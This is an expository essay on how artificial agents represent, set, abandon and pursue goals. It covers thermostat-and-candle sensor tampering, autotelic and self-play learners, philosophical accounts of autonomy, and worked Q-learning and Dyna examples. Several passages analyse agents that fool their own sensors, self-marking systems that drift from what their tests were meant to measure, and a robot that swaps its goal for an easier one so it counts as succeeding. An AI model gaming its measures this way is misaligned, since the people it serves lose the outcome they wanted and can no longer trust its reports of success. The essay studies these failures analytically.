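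The remedy works only if the agent values futures by what its model implies now, rather than by what it would believe later. Before the agent lights the candle, its model implies that the room will stay cold. If it could also erase its memory of lighting the candle, it would afterwards infer from the sensor reading that the room was warm. An agent that valued futures by that later belief would therefore light the candle and erase the memory.

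Hibbard also acknowledged that the designer has to write the utility function before the agent learns its model. The function must therefore describe what to look for, and the agent has to match that description to something in the model. He accepted that this requires assumptions about the environment and would not work in every possible environment, though he expected it to work for agents that people design for the physical world.

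The matching can easily go wrong. Suppose the description is "the temperature that best explains the thermometer's readings". The air temperature around the sensor explains the readings better than the room temperature does, especially when a candle is burning under it. An agent that followed this description would still light the candle, even though its utility function is defined over states of the world.

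### A model made from sensor data

Even with the right description, the agent builds its model from its observations. Suppose it wakes up to a reading of 20 °C. Beforehand, it gave a probability of 0.50 to a warm room, 0.49 to a cold room with no candle, and 0.01 to a cold room where somebody has placed a candle. The reading rules out only the cold room without a candle, so the probability of a warm room becomes

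$$\frac{0.50}{0.50 + 0.01} \approx 0.98.$$

The agent leaves the boiler off. If there is a candle, the agent makes the same mistake as the thermostat. Model-based utility removes an agent's motive to deceive itself, but doesn't protect it from being deceived by others.

It doesn't protect the agent from its own false beliefs either. If the agent believes with probability 0.9 that a candle can heat the whole room, then $V_s$ is 0.9 for the candle and 0.8 for the boiler, so the agent lights the candle, expecting it to heat the room. The thermometer then reads 20 °C whether or not the belief is true, so the reading can't correct it. The agent needs another source of information, such as a thermometer across the room.

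A reasonable test of whether a system's goal is directed at the world is what the system does once it has evidence that a reading is false. Requiring that no false reading ever mislead it would be too strict, because no person would meet that standard. Suppose each system gets a camera that shows the candle. The thermostat has no way to use the picture. The agent with utility $u(o)$ can use it to work out that the room is cold, but leaves the candle where it is because the reading is already at the target. The agent with utility $u(s)$ lowers its estimate of the room's temperature and turns on the boiler.

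### Goals that shape the model

So far, we have treated the model as given and the goal as picking out states within it. Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, propose that the goal also determines which states the agent distinguishes. Someone crossing a road needs to know the state of the pedestrian signal, but when hailing a taxi, the same person needs to know which approaching cars are free taxis.

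They define an *experience* as a sequence of actions and observations, and a goal as a ranking of probability distributions over experiences. Distributions that are ranked equally belong to the same *telic state*, from the Greek word for an end. In a simplified example, six routes lead from a person's home to the park. If she only wants to reach the park, all six belong to one telic state. If she also wants coffee on the way, they split into the routes that pass her favourite café and those that don't. Learning then means changing her policy until it produces experiences close to those of a desirable telic state.

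For a heating agent whose goal is a thermometer reading of 20 °C, a warm room and a cold room with a candle by the thermometer are the same state. The two are different states only if the goal is about the room. This partly answers Hibbard's matching problem, because the agent would build its categories around the goal instead of having to find the goal among categories it had built for other reasons.

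It helps less with deception. Amir and colleagues define goals over sequences of experiences, so their goals are closer to $u(o)$ than to $u(s)$, although a whole sequence contains much more than one reading. If the agent lights a candle itself, the sequence includes that action, and the goal can rank it below mending the boiler. But if somebody else hides a candle under the only thermometer, the sequence may be the same as in a warm room. They also assume a fixed model of the environment, leave aside how the agent acquires it, and say that the agent's model is typically imperfect.

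Their proposal also suggests that changing an agent's goal takes more than changing a setting. An agent whose only goal has been the thermometer reading has had no reason to learn which of its actions warm the room and which warm only the thermometer. If its owner then gives it the goal of a warm room, it has to learn that difference before it can choose the boiler over the candle.

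## Goals a system sets for itself

The heating agent's new goal came from its owner. An agent could set its own goal in any of four senses, listed here roughly from weakest to strongest. It might choose the subgoals on the way to a goal that somebody else gave it, choose which of several given goals to pursue, or generate a goal that nobody gave it. It might also have a goal because of how it keeps itself in existence, as an animal seeks food. Authors who say that a true agent sets its own goals differ in which of these senses they mean.

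### Choosing subgoals and choosing goals

A driverless taxi chooses a subgoal when it works out that it must change lanes before the next junction. Chai and Railton count such a car as an agent. In *Deterministic Autonomous Systems* (1991), Covrigaru and Lindsay don't consider it autonomous, because a subgoal depends on the goal above it. If the passenger cancels the trip, the car no longer needs to change lanes.

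Covrigaru and Lindsay require a system to choose among several *top-level goals*, which are goals it could pursue independently of its others. A chess computer doesn't meet this requirement because it can only play chess, but a person deciding between television and the cinema does, even if she had both options beforehand. The goals need not be new, because new goals are easy to get. An operating system acquires one whenever a user starts a program, and a random generator could keep producing them.

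They also expect some goals to be *homeostatic*. "Wash the dishes in the sink" ends when the sink is empty, but "make sure there are always clean dishes in the cupboard" becomes active again whenever the clean ones run out. A system without any goals of this kind could run out of things to do.

Ackoff's purposeful systems choose among ends too, but they must be able to change their goals while conditions stay the same. Version D of the delivery robot fails if it always takes the heaviest parcel first, since the same shelf of parcels always leads to the same choice. The strictness of this requirement depends on which conditions must stay the same. If only the surroundings must, D passes with a counter that makes it alternate between two recipients. If the machine's internal state must also stay the same, no deterministic machine can pass, because only chance could change the choice.

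Choosing by chance does little to give a system goals of its own either. Ackoff defines a goal as a preferred outcome, and measures how much a system values an outcome by the probability that the system produces it when all the alternatives are equally certain to be available. If D tosses a fair coin to choose between Ann and Ben, each has a value of 0.5, so D prefers neither and has no goal. If the coin is weighted to pick Ann seven times in ten, D prefers Ann and so has a goal. But Ackoff also says that purposeful systems display will, and it is hard to believe that a weighted coin supplies it.

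### Generating goals from motivations

Some authors require the system to produce its goals as well as choose among them. Luck and d'Inverno (1995), in *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy*, distinguish objects, agents and autonomous agents. An agent is an object with a goal, which can be someone else's. A coffee cup is an agent while someone uses it to hold coffee, and only an object when it is not in use. An autonomous agent also has *motivations*, which generate its goals.

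A motivation can give rise to goals but, unlike a goal, doesn't describe a state of the world. Greed, for example, may give rise to the goal of robbing a bank. Luck and d'Inverno imagine a robot on a car production line with three motivations: achievement, hunger and self-preservation. It normally generates the goal of fitting tyres, but it may generate the goal of recharging when its battery runs low, or of pausing when it is about to overheat.

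They left open how a motivation turns into a goal. Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe, in *Autonomy*, later gave each motivation a strength, so that hunger grows while the agent goes without food and shrinks when it eats. Suppose the tyre robot's achievement has a constant strength of 5 and its hunger has a strength of

$$10\,(1 - b),$$

where $b$ is the charge in the battery as a fraction of a full one. If the stronger motivation determines the goal, the robot fits tyres until the battery is half empty and then goes to recharge.

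This robot is autonomous by Luck and d'Inverno's definition. But its designer could have produced the same behaviour with a list of two goals and a rule for switching between them, which Covrigaru and Lindsay would describe as choosing among given goals. Whether the robot generates a goal or selects one seems to depend on whether the designer listed the options in advance. A goal the designer never thought of would be a clearer example of generation.

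### Agents that choose what to practise

Researchers in machine learning have built agents that come closer to this. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2022) surveyed them in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*. An *autotelic* agent, from the Greek for "self" and "end", learns to represent, generate and pursue its own goals. Each goal comes with a test of success, so the agent can score itself without a reward from outside. It works in a loop:

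1. Sample a goal.
2. Attempt it, using a policy that takes the goal as one of its inputs.
3. Score the attempt with that goal's test.
4. Adjust the policy in the light of the score.
5. Update the record of how well it does on each goal, which affects what it samples next.

Many of these agents prefer goals on which they are improving. If $C_g$ is the agent's success rate on goal $g$, its *learning progress* is the difference between its recent and its earlier success rates:

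$$LP_g = C_g^{\text{recent}} - C_g^{\text{earlier}}.$$

A system called CURIOUS, which Colas and colleagues described in 2019, controlled a simulated robot arm and sampled among $N$ kinds of goal with probability

$$P(g) = \frac{\varepsilon}{N} + (1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{|LP_g|}{\sum_h |LP_h|}.$$

The small number $\varepsilon$ gives every goal some chance of a trial. Take $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and the following four goals:

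| Goal | Earlier success | Recent success | Chance of being sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touch a cube | 98% | 98% | 5% |
| Push a cube | 40% | 60% | 58% |
| Stack two cubes | 5% | 15% | 32% |
| Move a cube that is out of reach | 0% | 0% | 5% |

The arm spends most of its time on pushing, and turns to stacking once its pushing stops improving. It rarely practices what it has mastered or what it can't do. The formula uses the size of the progress and ignores its sign, so CURIOUS can also return to goals on which the arm is getting worse, either because it is forgetting a skill or because the researchers have disturbed one of its sensors.

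Estimates of progress are noisy. Suppose success at a goal is a coin toss that practice can't improve. If the agent compares its last ten attempts with the ten before, the two success rates will differ by about 0.18 on average. That is almost as large as the real progress on pushing, so the agent would waste much of its practice on the coin toss. With a hundred attempts in each group, the average difference falls to about 0.06, but making that many attempts at each of thousands of goals takes a long time. In *MAGELLAN* (2025), Gaven and colleagues used a language model to predict progress on one goal from progress on goals with similar meanings, so the agent didn't have to try each goal many times.

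In CURIOUS, the researchers still defined the kinds of goals. In *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (2020), Colas and colleagues let a simulated agent make up goals by recombining words from a scripted partner, which described what the agent had just done. After hearing about growing animals and, in other sentences, the names of plants, the agent could set itself the goal of growing a plant, a goal its partner had never mentioned. Animals grew when the agent brought them food or water, so it tried both on the plants. Only water worked, and with practice the agent learned to bring water. The agent generated this goal itself, but it used a recombination rule that its programmers had written.

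### Systems that write their own exercises

*Absolute Zero* (2025), by Zhao and colleagues, applies a similar idea to large language models. One model both proposes programming tasks and solves them. A task consists of a short program, an input and an output, with one part hidden. For example, if the program adds 3 to a number and doubles the result, an input of 4 gives 14. The model may have to work out the output, find an input that gives 14, or write the program from several examples of inputs and outputs. A Python interpreter runs the code to check that proposed tasks are valid and answers are correct.

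The model receives a reward of 1 for a correct solution. For proposing a task, its reward depends on $\bar r$, the share of several attempts at that task that succeed:

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar r = 0 \text{ or } \bar r = 1 \\ 1 - \bar r & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The model earns a reward of 0.875 for proposing a task it solves in one of eight attempts, 0.5 for one it solves in four of eight, and nothing for one it always or never solves. As the model improves, its old tasks stop earning rewards, so it has to propose harder ones. The model creates its own exercises, although it had already learned from a lot of human text before this training began.

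The three types of task, the interpreter, both reward formulas and the procedure that adjusts the model stay fixed. The model can propose a program that no person has written, but it can't switch to a subject other than programming.

In *R-Zero* (2025), Huang and colleagues removed the interpreter. One copy of a model writes mathematical questions, another answers each question several times, and the most common answer is used as the key. As the questions got harder, the most common answer was wrong more often, so the solver was learning from a less accurate key. A system that sets and marks its own exercises can end up like the heating controller with its candle, passing a test that no longer measures what it was meant to measure.

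In the July 2026 version of their paper, Chai and Railton mention "Absolute Zero" systems as a promising extension of AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself. AlphaZero's developers argued that it played better as they removed human input, but it could not choose whether to try to win. Absolute Zero has more freedom because it chooses its own tasks, but it chooses them to earn a fixed reward. Although the tasks are new, in Covrigaru and Lindsay's terms they are closer to subgoals than to top-level goals, because the system has no choice about what they are for.

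### A criterion the system did not choose

The same difficulty arises for any system that is supposed to set its own goals:

1. A system that sets a goal does so either by some criterion or at random.
2. A goal picked at random is no more the system's own than one that somebody else picked.
3. If there is a criterion, either the system chose it or it didn't.
4. If it did, it needed an earlier criterion for that choice, and a system with a finite past can't have made infinitely many such choices.
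5. So every goal it sets depends in the end on a criterion it didn't choose.

Covrigaru and Lindsay accept something close to this conclusion. They write that all the goals a system ever has are "in one way or another determined by its initial structure", so they require only that a system choose among goals. Luck and d'Inverno introduced motivations partly to stop a different regress, in which each agent adopts its goal from another agent. A motivated agent stops this regress because its goals originate with it. But this leaves open where its motivations, such as greed or hunger, came from, and Luck and colleagues allow that they may be a fixed and innate set.

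The obvious reply is that people didn't choose their criteria either. Nobody chose to like sweet food or to care what others think of them. Evolution and upbringing gave people the preferences they use to choose careers and friends, yet most of us still say that their goals are their own. If a robot's goals aren't its own because it didn't choose the criterion behind them, then people's goals aren't their own either.

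In *Software Agents with Concerns of Their Own*, Botelho, Nunes and colleagues (2015) make a related reply to the claim that only living things have motives of their own. They argue that a bacterium's internal state and the forces on it determine what it does, so it follows rules just as a program does. They see no reason in principle why programs couldn't develop concerns too, if creatures with concerns evolved from organisms like this. Their argument is about what is possible and doesn't show that any existing program has concerns.

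The comparison with evolution is imperfect because nobody wanted humans to like sugar, whereas a designer who gives a robot the goal of delivering parcels usually wants them delivered, so the goal can belong to the designer instead of the robot. Upbringing is a better comparison. Parents may want their daughter to become a doctor and raise her accordingly, and she may still come to hold the ambition as her own.

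The ambition is probably hers because she can now examine it. She can notice that she hates hospitals, weigh that against the ambition and give it up. She can also try to change the criteria by which she judges her goals, as people do when they try to care less about money. She has to judge each criterion by others, so she can't evaluate them all at once, but there are few she could never revise. The autotelic agents described above can drop any particular goal, but nothing they learn could make them stop preferring learning progress.

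Luck and colleagues report that the philosopher Aaron Sloman distinguished motives that specify goals from second-order motives, which generate new motives or settle conflicts between existing ones. A program with second-order motives could revise more of itself than CURIOUS can. Its programmer would still have written the top layer, so by the regress argument its goals would be no more its own than CURIOUS's are. But if what matters is how much of itself a system can revise, the program would be closer to the daughter than CURIOUS is.

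### Norms that come from staying alive

Some authors think that a self-set goal needs a different kind of origin, which no amount of choosing can supply. Barandiaran and Moreno (2008), in *Adaptivity*, argue that only a self-maintaining system can be truly adaptive. Their argument has four main steps:

1. Adapting means adjusting well. A liquid adjusts to the shape of its container without doing anything better or worse, so adaptation implies a *norm*, a standard of good and bad.
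2. If a designer or user imposes the norm, it belongs to that person and not to the system.
3. A system has a norm of its own only if its existence depends on its own processes working as they should.
4. Living things are like this, and thermostats, missiles and present robots are not.

Barandiaran and Moreno use a cell as their model for the third step. Its membrane pumps substances in and out, which keeps their concentrations at the levels that certain chemical reactions need. Those reactions sustain the chemistry that builds the membrane. If the pumping fails, the cell falls apart, so pumping correctly is good for the cell whatever an observer thinks. A thermostat, by contrast, is unharmed if it lets the room go cold, and Barandiaran and Moreno regard talk of its purpose as a metaphor.

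Barandiaran and Moreno don't consider self-maintenance enough either. A candle flame and a hurricane keep themselves going for a while, but they can't correct for changes in conditions. An adaptive system also needs a partly separate mechanism that detects and corrects problems. For example, when *E. coli* runs short of glucose but lactose is available, the lactose helps switch on genes that let the bacterium digest it. *Buchnera*, a bacterium that lives inside the cells of certain insects, has such stable surroundings that it has lost most such mechanisms. Barandiaran and Moreno count it as alive but not as adaptive.

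The first step is sound, but the norm it requires need not be the system's own. Version C of the delivery robot improves by its owner's standard for delivering parcels, and that improvement is real even if C has no stake in it.

For the second step, Barandiaran and Moreno give the example of a remote-controlled robot. They are right that the operator does any adapting, but the operator supplies both the norm and every movement, so the example doesn't show which of the two matters. A courier whose employer tells her to deliver a parcel also has a goal from outside, but if she finds the door locked and gets in through the kitchen, she is the one who has adapted. They could reply that she took the job to earn a living, so a norm of her own underlies the delivery. But we can see that she found the way in without knowing why she took the job.

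The tyre robot is a test case for the third step because it has to recharge to keep working. If it fails to recharge, it stops, but its body stays intact and someone can plug it in a month later, whereas a cell without energy decays. If the robot kept its program in memory that goes blank when the power fails, it would lose more when it ran out of power, but it still wouldn't make any of its own parts. Barandiaran and Moreno require a system to produce only *some* of the conditions for its existence, so a robot that also repaired its own wiring would be hard to exclude completely. They suggest building robots that maintain their own organisation at the level of behaviour.

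Human goals that don't serve survival are a bigger problem. By the norm of self-maintenance, refusing food is bad for a prisoner on hunger strike. Barandiaran and Moreno do allow for organisms that regulate themselves badly, such as one that steadily holds its temperature at a harmful 42 °C. But the prisoner's case is different because she knows what the strike is doing to her body, and by her own standards she would fail by eating.

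Barandiaran and Moreno expected the nervous system to give rise to norms beyond those of metabolism. Barandiaran and Rama develop this idea in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*. A habit maintains itself because each repetition makes the next more likely. A single habit is more like a parasite than a subject. But when many habits depend on each other, the network they form needs certain conditions to continue, and an action can be good or bad for that network. The prisoner's refusal might then be right by the norms of a life made up of promises, friendships and political work.

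This proposal fits the hunger strike much better, but it weakens the case against machines, because a web of habits is a pattern of behaviour and a robot might have one. Barandiaran and Rama could answer that human habits still depend on a living body. It also has trouble with bad habits. A smoker's cigarettes may hold together her coffee breaks, her friendships and her way of coping with stress. Quitting would damage that web, but most smokers who try to quit don't think they are making a mistake.

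The argument shows that things can go well or badly for a cell in a way they can't for a thermostat, but not that only a self-maintaining system can keep a goal and find new means to it. It also shows why the four senses of "self-set" can't be ranked so that each includes the ones below it. *E. coli* has goals that come from its own organisation, so it meets Barandiaran and Moreno's condition, but it doesn't choose them, so it fails Ackoff's. The tyre robot generates its own goals by Luck and d'Inverno's definition, but none of them comes from keeping itself in existence.

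### Giving up a goal

A system that can set goals can also drop them, which seems to conflict with the idea that adaptive goal pursuit means keeping a goal under obstruction. But some goals become unreachable, and a robot that keeps trying a bricked-up door forever resembles James's iron filings. Barandiaran and Rama count "coherent abandonment" as one of the proper ways for goal-directed behaviour to end.

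Dusparic and Cardozo (2021), in *Adaptation to Unknown Situations as the Holy Grail of Learning-Based Self-Adaptive Systems*, set out what a system must do when it can't meet a goal. It must recognise that the goal can't be met, and work out whether it can come close to it and whether partial success is better than none. Then it must find a substitute and learn to achieve it, or ask a person for a new goal.

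Recognising an unreachable goal is difficult because a hard goal looks the same at first. Suppose a robot starts out 80 per cent confident that a goal is reachable, and that each attempt succeeds with probability $s$ if it is. After $n$ failures in a row, its confidence should be

$$\frac{0.8\,(1-s)^n}{0.8\,(1-s)^n + 0.2}.$$

If attempts at a reachable goal usually work, with $s = 0.7$, three failures lower the probability that the goal is reachable to about 10 per cent, and giving up is reasonable. If only one attempt in ten works even when the goal is reachable, the same three failures leave that probability at 74 per cent. An agent that follows learning progress can't tell an impossible goal from one that needs a thousand attempts before the first success, since its progress is zero on both. The occasional random trials in CURIOUS give the agent a chance to find out later whether the goal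 is reachable.

Some goals are worth keeping even when the system knows it will never reach them. Ackoff calls such an end an *ideal* if the system can approach it without limit. For example, scientists can't make error-free observations, but they can keep reducing the error. A laboratory that stopped aiming for error-free observations because they are impossible would do worse science.

Replacing a goal carries the opposite risk, because any system that is free to change its goals can make itself successful by choosing an easier one. Suppose the delivery robot can't reach the recipient, so it replaces "deliver the parcel" with "put the parcel down somewhere". Its success rate rises from 0 to 100 per cent, and its efficiency in Ackoff's sense, measured against the new goal, is as high as it can be, even though the recipient still has no parcel.

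The comparison needs a standard that stays the same when the goal changes, usually the higher goal that the old one served. If the recipient has moved, a robot that sends the parcel to her new address still gets it to her. It has adapted, because it has given up one goal but kept the higher one, as it does when it changes routes. Putting the parcel down in the corridor does not serve the purpose of the delivery, so it is a failure even if the robot has made that its new goal.

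When someone gives up a top-level goal, there is no higher goal to settle whether she adapted or merely gave in. She can weigh the loss of an ambition she held for its own sake against her other ambitions, but she may never be sure. A robot that works for someone else has an easier option. Dusparic and Cardozo suggest that it could tell a person that it can't reach the goal, list the states it can reach, and let them choose.

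## How a reinforcement learning agent revises its means

A reinforcement learning agent usually can't give up its goal, because its designer has fixed the rule that hands out rewards. It can only change how it goes about earning them. Seifert, Sealander and colleagues (2023), in *From reinforcement learning to agency*, describe the usual way of writing such a problem down, a *Markov decision process*. Its main ingredients are:

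- the *reward function* $r(s,a)$, which gives the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$
- the *transition probabilities* $p(s' \mid s,a)$, which give the chance that this action leads to state $s'$
- the *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less
- the agent's policy $\pi(a \mid s)$, which gives the probability of each action in each state.

Locking a door changes $p$, because the action "go through the door" now leaves the robot where it was. The reward function $r$ stays the same, so the task is still to reach the room, but the agent needs a different $\pi$.

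### The return and the Q-learning update

The agent learns to increase its *return*, the discounted sum of the rewards that follow time $t$:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

Here $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at time $t$, $R_{t+2}$ is the one after that, and so on. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 counts as 1 if it follows the next action, 0.9 if it comes one step later and 0.81 if it comes two steps later. Discounting therefore favours short routes, even if the reward function doesn't include distance.

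The agent doesn't know its future rewards, so it has to estimate them. In *Q-learning*, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, it keeps a number $Q(s,a)$ for each action in each state. This number estimates the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and choosing the best actions from then on. After every step, the agent corrects the estimate for the action it has just taken:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

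Here $r$ is the reward the agent has just received, $s'$ is the state it has arrived in, and the "max" term is the highest estimate for any action $a'$ available there. The bracket is the gap between the action's value as estimated from this step and the old estimate. The *learning rate* $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, determines how much of that gap the agent closes.

A *greedy* agent always takes the action with the highest estimate, so its policy changes when another action's estimate becomes the highest. The update formula takes the reward as a number from outside and cannot change the rule that produced it.

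The idea that one number per step can express a goal is an assumption. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) discusses the *reward hypothesis*, which holds that all goals can be well thought of as maximising expected cumulative reward. The paper reports a proof that a reward function of the usual kind can represent a set of preferences only if they satisfy five axioms. One axiom requires a definite ranking of every pair of outcomes, so such a function cannot represent the preferences of someone who considers happiness and justice impossible to compare. This requirement matters little for a delivery robot, since a delivered parcel is plainly better than an undelivered one.

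### The locked door, step by step

Suppose a robot stands in front of a door. It can reach its goal in three steps through the door or in six by a detour. The robot gets a reward of 1 on arrival and 0 for every other step, with a discount factor of 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.5. The reward comes with the third step on the door route, so that route is worth $0.9^2 = 0.81$. The detour is worth $0.9^5$, or about 0.59. The robot has learned both values.

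Then someone locks the door. Trying it now leaves the robot in the same place with no reward, so $s'$ is the same as $s$ and $r$ is 0. The highest estimate in that place is still the door's own, which makes the update

$$Q \leftarrow Q + 0.5\,(0 + 0.9\,Q - Q) = 0.95\,Q.$$

Each failed try reduces the door's current value by 5 per cent. After six failures, the value has fallen from 0.81 to 0.595, still just above the detour's 0.590. The seventh failure lowers it to 0.566, so the robot takes the detour.

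The robot tries a door that doesn't open seven times because in Q-learning each failure counts as a delay. The formula uses the value of the best next action, and by the robot's own estimates that action is to try the door again. One failure is therefore equivalent to one wasted step, which would reduce the value by 10 per cent, but the learning rate halves the reduction.

A planner with a map does much better, switching to the detour after one failure. After the first bump, it records that this action leads nowhere and recalculates every value. Trying the door again and then taking the detour is worth $0.9 \times 0.59$, or about 0.53, which is less than the 0.59 for taking the detour straight away.

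| Agent | Failed tries before it takes the detour |
|---|---|
| Greedy Q-learner, as above | 7 |
| The same, with a learning rate of 0.1 | 32 |
| The same, with a detour of 12 steps | 19 |
| The same, with a reward of −0.1 for each bump | 3 |
| The same, but with the detour's value still at 0 | Never switches |
| Planner that corrects its map | 1 |
| Frozen policy that always tries the door | Never switches |

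The penalty for bumps works well, but adding it means changing the reward function, which the designer has to do because the robot can't.

The Q-learner that never switches hasn't yet learned the detour's value. The door's value shrinks but never reaches 0, so the greedy robot pushes at the door forever, like James's iron filings against the card. This is why most learning agents sometimes act at random. Even then, the robot must reach the goal six times before its estimate for taking the detour at the door rises, because the first arrival raises only the estimate for the last step before the goal, and each later arrival extends the increase one step further back.

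### Sutton's mazes

Planning can speed this up if the agent learns its own map as it goes. Richard Sutton's *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* describes a family of programs, called *Dyna*, that do this. After each real step, a Dyna program records where the step led and what reward it brought. It then uses these records to take imaginary steps, and updates its estimates as if those steps had really happened. In one small maze, a version with 100 imaginary steps per real step generally found and followed the shortest path by its fourth trip.

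Sutton then changed the maze while the programs were running. The programs took ten imaginary steps for each real one. In the *blocking* experiment, a short path to the goal was open for the first 1,000 steps. He then closed it, opened a longer one elsewhere, and ran the programs for another 2,000 steps. He averaged the results over 50 runs. An older design, Dyna-AHC, earned almost no reward after the change. Dyna-Q, which uses Q-learning, reliably found the new path after about 800 steps.

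That is much slower than the planner at the locked door, but the task was harder. The planner already knew its detour, whereas the longer path in the maze opened only when the short one closed. Dyna-Q's map soon showed that the old path was blocked, but the program then had to wander until it found the opening.

In the *shortcut* experiment, only a long path was open for the first 3,000 steps. Sutton then opened a shorter path and left the long one open. Dyna-Q kept using the long path and never found the shortcut.

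The two experiments turn out differently because acting on an error exposes it in only one of them. An agent that wrongly treats a path as open will walk down it and hit the barrier. If it wrongly treats a path as closed, it stays away, and its usual route still works, so nothing reveals the error. More planning doesn't help, because every simulated step uses the same outdated map. The greedy Q-learner has the same problem once it has switched to the detour, as Version C did after it switched to the kitchen.

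Sutton's remedy, in a version called Dyna-Q+, was an *exploration bonus*. When the program updates an estimate, it replaces the reward $r$ with

$$r + \kappa\sqrt{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of steps since it last really tried that action in that state, and $\kappa$ is a small constant. An action becomes more attractive the longer the program has neglected it. The imaginary steps spread the bonus backwards, so the program can plan a long trip just to check something at the far end. Dyna-Q+ was the only one of the three programs to find the shortcut.

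Checking takes time, so the bonus can reduce the agent's reward. Dyna-Q+ earned slightly less than the others in the first 3,000 steps of the shortcut experiment, when there was nothing new to find. Sutton expected it to do worse in the long run in a maze that never changes, and suggested that another learning process could adjust $\kappa$ to how changeable the world is.

In the locked-door example, the planner values the door at 0.53 and the detour at 0.59, so it will try the door again once the bonus exceeds roughly 0.06. With $\kappa = 0.001$, this takes about 3,600 steps, or 600 deliveries. The robot should check more often than that unless the door almost never opens again, because a check wastes one step if the door is still locked, while an unlocked door saves three steps on every delivery.

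### When learning stops

Dyna-Q+ never stops learning, but engineers commonly train a policy, freeze its parameters and then put it to use. Abel and colleagues see this as part of a wider tendency in their field to treat learning as a search for a solution, after which the agent can stop. That makes sense for backgammon or Go, where the rules never change. Abel and colleagues would like researchers to study agents that keep improving indefinitely as well, though they leave open how to evaluate an agent when there is no best policy for it to reach.

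*Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists several practical reasons to freeze a policy: the device may be unable to compute the updates, the learning settings may need careful tuning, and training on a new task can make a network lose what it learned on earlier ones. For example, a robot could lose some of its skill on ramps while learning to handle a locked door.

Living things adapt without any such freeze, sometimes to conditions their ancestors never met. Seifert and colleagues describe flatworms that experimenters kept in a barium solution. Barium blocks channels that cells need, and the worms' heads degenerated. Within a week or two, the worms grew new heads that could tolerate barium, after their cells had turned a handful of genes up or down. Flatworms don't encounter barium in the wild, so evolution can't have supplied a specific response to it. Seifert and colleagues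 think engineers have paid too little attention to such responses, but they also say that nobody understands well how the cells find the right genes, so engineers can't yet copy the method.

### Adapting with fixed parameters

A frozen policy can still change what it does if it has a memory. The usual name for this is *in-context reinforcement learning*, and Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, write such a policy as

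$$\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t, C_t), \qquad \theta \text{ fixed}.$$

The action $a_t$ depends on the current observation $o_t$ and on the *context* $C_t$, a record of what the agent has recently seen, done and received. The parameters $\theta$ stay the same, so the agent adapts only through $C_t$.

A thermostat also has a fixed rule and a memory, so its equation has the same form. The agent differs in how its rule came to use its memory. In *meta-learning*, or learning to learn, the designers train the policy on many different tasks and let it attempt each one several times, keeping its memory between attempts. A policy gets more reward if it uses early attempts to find out what kind of task it faces, so training adjusts $\theta$ until the policy does this.

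Suppose the delivery robot trains in thousands of buildings, and in half of them the door on the short route is locked. The best policy is to try the door once and, if it doesn't open, take the detour on every later trip. In a new building, the trained robot switches to the detour after one failure instead of the Q-learner's seven, and none of its parameters change. But if the designers wipe its memory every night, it will try the locked door again every morning, as Version B does. If every door in training had been open, training would not have rewarded the robot for using its memory this way.

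In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023) showed that this can work on a large scale. The team trained its Adaptive Agent, or AdA, in a simulated 3D world with more than $10^{40}$ possible tasks. Many tasks had hidden rules about what happens when objects meet. For example, bringing a yellow sphere near a black cube might make both vanish and other objects appear. Each attempt lasted 10 to 40 seconds. The world then reset, but AdA kept its memory until it had finished with that task.

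On tasks it had never seen, AdA first experimented, then found a solution and then improved it, all within minutes. It adapted about as quickly as trained human players. Networks whose memory let them look back at particular earlier moments could adapt to these tasks, but a standard recurrent network, which has to compress its whole past into one running summary, could not.

*LocoFormer* (2025) applies the method to physical robots. Its single policy controls a variety of legged and wheeled machines, using a long record of its own movements to adjust to whichever body it is controlling. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* adds a limit on how much harm or cost the agent may incur, and the agent adjusts its behaviour to that limit while it works out a new task.

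These results mostly concern working out an unfamiliar situation rather than coping with changes in a familiar one. The hidden rules of each task stayed the same across all of AdA's attempts. Run and Ding similarly argue that many of the field's tests measure success on new tasks or improvement with longer context, neither of which shows that an agent can recover after the world changes. They want researchers to report how quickly performance returns after a change and how badly outdated context affects it.

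The more outdated successes an agent remembers, the longer it can take to adapt. Suppose an agent gives equal weight to everything it remembers, and the kitchen route works seven times in ten. If the agent remembers ten successes at the door, the door's success rate drops below 70 per cent only after five failures. If it remembers a hundred successes, that takes 43 failures. The agent could adapt faster by forgetting old trips, but then it would have to relearn what it had forgotten if the old conditions came back.

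Memory and parameters can also work together. *In-Context Learning for Robots* (2026), a survey, distinguishes where a robot stores what it has learned from how long it keeps it. A written memory can last for years without any training, and engineers can reset updated parameters after a single task. The survey also suggests testing what the updates contributed by restoring the old parameters and seeing how much of the improvement disappears. For agents built on language models, *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) compares memory and parameter updates under one protocol. Its findings suggest that updating parameters through reinforcement learning can improve how an agent uses the experience it has kept in memory.

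### Policies that take the goal as an input

The Q-learner's numbers are all about one goal. If its owner wants the next parcel in a different room, the old estimates are mostly useless and the robot has to learn new ones. A *goal-conditioned* policy avoids this by treating the goal as one of its inputs:

$$\pi(a \mid s, g)$$

The designers train the agent on many goals $g$ and reward it for reaching whichever one it was given. The same policy can then take the agent to room 7 or room 12 without further training. Agents that generate their own goals, like those Colas and colleagues surveyed, rely on policies of this kind.

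AdA has a memory and is also goal-conditioned, meaning that it receives an encoded goal along with its observations. Each goal is a statement about the world that is either true or false, and AdA gets a reward only while the statement is true. Its memory helps it work out how to bring about what the goal specifies.

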